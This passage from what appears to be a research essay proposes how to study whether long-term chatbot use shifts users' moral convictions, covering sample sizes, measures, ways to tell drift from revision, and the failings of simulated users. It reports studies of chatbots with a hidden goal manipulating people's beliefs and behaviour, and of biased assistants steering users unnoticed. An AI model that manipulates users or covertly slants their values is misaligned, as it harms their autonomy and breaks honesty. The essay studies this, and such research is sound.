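The fourth row matters most for moral conviction. To learn whether people with strong convictions shift less, a researcher has to estimate the effect in each half of the sample and compare the two. Each estimate rests on half as many people, and the comparison combines the uncertainty of both, so it needs a sample four times as large to be as precise as an estimate of the overall effect. Detecting convergence also takes a large sample. If ratings follow a bell curve and there is no earlier measure, detecting a 5% narrowing in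 the standard deviation would take about 3,000 people per group.

This arithmetic can be checked against the trial by Velez and colleagues. With 2,566 people in the main comparison and no earlier measures, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the estimate) would have been about 0.04 standard deviations. The researchers reduced it to 0.018 by using six earlier ratings of basic income and other information about participants. This implies a correlation of nearly 0.9 between this earlier information and the final answers. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.05 (2.8 × 0.018), so a trial of that size could comfortably detect d = 0.1.

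Such a trial would not be very expensive either. Velez and colleagues paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations and $2 for each weekly survey. At those rates, a year would cost $312 per person, or about $350,000 for two groups of 565, plus the cost of running the chatbot.

### What to measure

A trial that asked only about people's position would miss de-moralization and the handing over of moral questions, since both can happen without changing the ratings. A better set of measures for Ruth would start with four or more questions about how wrong it is to eat meat, to reduce noise, followed by the three conviction items and a question about certainty. Researchers would ask all of these before introducing the chatbot and every month or two afterwards.

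The surveys should also include cases that participants have never discussed with the chatbot, so that people can't repeat remembered verdicts, as they may have done in the study where chatbots argued from a moral theory. Researchers could write 60 cases about animals, such as leather car seats, zoos and gelatine capsules, and present a random ten in each survey. Afterwards, they could search each participant's chats and set aside any case that had come up. If Ruth became more lenient about zoos after a year of talking only about food, something more general than her verdicts on a few cases would have changed.

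Behaviour has to be measured separately, because people can sincerely say they will change and then carry on as before. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots talked with Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. A sizable minority reflected on their conduct, and some said they were willing to change. But the researchers found no difference in later behaviour between people who had talked with a chatbot and a control group, and even those who had reflective conversations did not noticeably improve. To measure Ruth's behaviour, researchers could thank her for completing a survey by offering her a meal voucher for either a vegetarian restaurant or a steakhouse. She could also keep a short diary of whom she asked about moral questions and whether she had formed a view before asking.

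The last measurement should come well after people stop using the chatbot. Rahman and colleagues saw a shift in values fade by the next task, while Teng and colleagues reported changed judgments after two weeks. Follow-ups at one and six months would show whether a year's drift lasts without continued use. Researchers should commit to both follow-ups before they see any results. Velez and colleagues had registered a second survey for four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment with manipulative chatbots, also measured beliefs only right after the conversation, and suggests a longer follow-up for future research.

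Using many measures raises the risk of a false positive. If a researcher runs six independent tests at the 5% level and the chatbot has no effect, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The researcher should name one main outcome in advance and treat the others as supporting evidence.

### Telling drift from revision

If the trial finds that people's convictions changed, researchers would next need to find out whether people changed their minds for reasons. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revised beliefs, which result from new evidence, from drifted beliefs, which result from the model's bias. Its test scenarios include a log of the new facts introduced in each session. Researchers could similarly log every new fact or argument about animals in Ruth's chats, then check whether her ratings moved after those entries or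 in the weeks between them.

A log can show what Ruth read but not what she thought of it, so researchers would have to ask her. Suppose after a year she no longer objects to mussels. If she revised her view, she should be able to say why, for instance because mussels have no brain. This test is weak on its own, since people are good at finding reasons afterwards and can forget a good argument that once convinced them.

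A stronger test is whether she stands by the change after learning what influenced her. The researchers would tell her that her chatbot had been set up to treat animal products as ordinary food and that people with a different version had become stricter, then ask whether she still accepts her new view. Anyone might back away from even a well-founded opinion after hearing this, so people with a neutral chatbot should get a similar message about something that really did influence them, such as the news. The result would point to drift only if the slanted group backed away more than the neutral group.

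Sharma and colleagues gave their model rating instructions that describe how such a retreat might look in ordinary chats. One sign is a user returning to say that an adopted value "didn't sit right" and blaming the AI's influence. The instructions exclude regret that the user attributes to a human advisor, life experience or independent reflection.

Researchers can also test whether the new view responds to evidence against the reason given for it. They could show Ruth a study suggesting that mussels react to injury as if in pain, and show other participants an equally long article about the damage mussel farms do. If her view rests on the belief that mussels feel nothing, the study should trouble her more than the article would. If she had drifted, there would be no particular reason to expect that difference, and she might ignore both or agree with whichever she had read last. People who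 had deferred to the chatbot's verdict, as many did in the experiments with moral advice, should respond more like someone who had drifted.

No test will classify every individual correctly, but random assignment lets researchers estimate how much of the extra change is drift. Suppose each group has 565 people. In the neutral group, 100 change their view and 60 of them pass the tests. In the slanted group, 140 change and 65 pass. The slanted chatbot has produced 40 extra changes, of which 5 look like revision and 35 like drift. This calculation assumes that the slant did not affect people who would have changed anyway, which is probably not quite true.

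### Is all moral learning social?

Someone might object that these tests hold chatbots to a standard that no other influence could meet. Children pick up their parents' morals long before they can weigh an argument. Ruth may have stopped eating meat because she admired a friend who had, and found her reasons later. If drift means change without reasons, much of everyone's moral education was drift, and singling out chatbots is just prejudice against a new kind of companion.

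The objection is right that a view absorbed from other people can be a good one, which is why the definition of drift doesn't say that the new view is worse. Researchers should therefore also put the same questions to people influenced by friends or newspapers. If Ruth learns that she owes her concern for animals to her friend, she will probably be grateful. If she would be just as content to owe a new view to a chatbot's settings, the change should trouble us less.

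But a chatbot differs from a friend in ways that don't depend on prejudice. Ruth knows roughly what her friend thinks and can allow for it, whereas most people who wrote with a biased assistant didn't notice the bias. Her friend influences a few dozen people, and other people have friends who pull them in other directions. A popular chatbot can push millions of people the same way, so a mistake could spread through a whole society, and its developer can change the direction with one update.

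After a year of drift, Ruth would judge the change by standards that may have drifted too, so her approval might only show that the drift had gone far. Researchers could partly address this by asking her at the beginning what would be a good reason to give up her view and what kinds of influence she would resent, then later comparing the change with her answers. Her earlier standards aren't necessarily better than her later ones, since she might have learned something in between. But a clear conflict between the change and her original answers would deserve a closer look.

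### Why simulated users can't settle the question

A researcher could use language models to simulate a thousand users talking with a chatbot every day for ten years, and finish within a week. However, several tests of such simulations give little reason to trust them on this subject.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with real ones. The researchers asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each subject, and asked again. Six models then simulated each participant, using the person's real starting opinion, demographic details and personality scores. On average, five of the six were not clearly biased in either direction, but for individuals the models were off by 0.64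 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. In all six, the simulated participants changed their opinions more often than the real ones did, but by smaller amounts, and the models generally gave too many neutral answers. The simulations failed altogether when the models weren't given the real starting opinions.

These errors are a particular problem for research on drift, because many small steps towards a neutral position would look like gradual movement towards a moderate chatbot's views. A simulation could therefore produce convincing drift even if real users would never have moved. Pohl and colleagues also warn that errors can build up over many rounds of simulation.

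Simulated people may not start with the values they are assigned. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, created about 1,200 characters from real answers to the World Values Survey and had them discuss contested topics in about 4,000 conversations. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the outset. Another 2 to 7% drifted during repeated conversations, but it is hard to learn much from this drift when most of the characters never showed their assigned values.

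*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) identifies a deeper problem, which would remain even if the simulated people seemed realistic. In a real trial, random assignment means that the two groups are alike at the start. But a language model uses the whole conversation to fill in whatever its instructions leave out. Suppose a researcher describes a simulated user only as a 34-year-old woman. If the chatbot talks about slaughterhouses, the model may play a woman who already cared about animals, because such women are more likely to have that conversation. If the chatbot talks about roast beef, the model may play someone else. The researcher would then be comparing two different women and mistaking the difference between them for an effect of the chatbot.

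The researchers propose a check that uses facts the chatbot could not have changed. For example, a researcher might ask the simulated users whether they grew up on a farm. If 10% say yes after one chatbot and 25% after the other, the two sets of users differ by 15 percentage points on something that happened decades before the conversation. Lin and colleagues found such shifts in several major families of models. Specifying more relevant details in advance reduced the problem, but specifying less relevant ones sometimes made it worse.

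Simulations are still useful for studying the chatbot's side of the conversation. Myakala and colleagues tested seven models on 2,400 scripted series of conversations, in which the user's views stayed fixed, changed with new evidence or came under pressure. Models that adapted most to the user resisted drift poorly, while models that stuck to facts tended not to recognize when a user had good reason to change. A researcher could use such tests to choose the chatbots for a trial, but would still need human participants to learn how the chatbots affect people.

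### Privacy, consent and developers' own tests

Companies hold most of the long-term records of chatbot use, and they have good reasons not to share them. A year of Ruth's chats would include details about her health, her job and her opinion of her brother, who never agreed to be part of a study. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people may disclose more in free text than they meant to, and that removing names doesn't fully solve this. They recommend asking for consent repeatedly during a study and analysing chats with methods that protect individual users. A drift study could also limit what it collects. The audit can measure the chatbot's leaning without any user's data, and participants could run software on their own devices that counts moral questions and sends only the totals.

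Consent is more difficult when a study tests whether people's convictions change without their noticing. Velez and colleagues told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, which was fair to them but may have put them on their guard. Secretly weakening a conviction that someone has lived by for six years would be more serious than shifting an opinion about basic income. A milder option is to randomly assign people to existing chatbots that lean different ways, since participants could have chosen any of these themselves. Researchers would then have to accept that the chatbots also differ in style, length and memory.

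Developers have begun to test whether their models can manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that Google DeepMind used for its Gemini 3 Pro model. In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a question of public policy, finance or health. Most then discussed the question with the model, which had a hidden goal and, in one version, instructions to use manipulative techniques. A control group instead read cards that favoured one side. Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, including with money. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so counting those techniques in transcripts cannot replace measuring changes in people's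 beliefs and behaviour.

Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests for harmful manipulation on these evaluations. They go further than most persuasion experiments by measuring behaviour and including people outside Europe and America. But they test what a model can do in one conversation when someone has given it a hidden goal. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards, likewise treats manipulation as a form of misuse that could cause large-scale harm. That definition doesn't cover gradual drift towards a chatbot's default leaning when nobody is misusing the chatbot.
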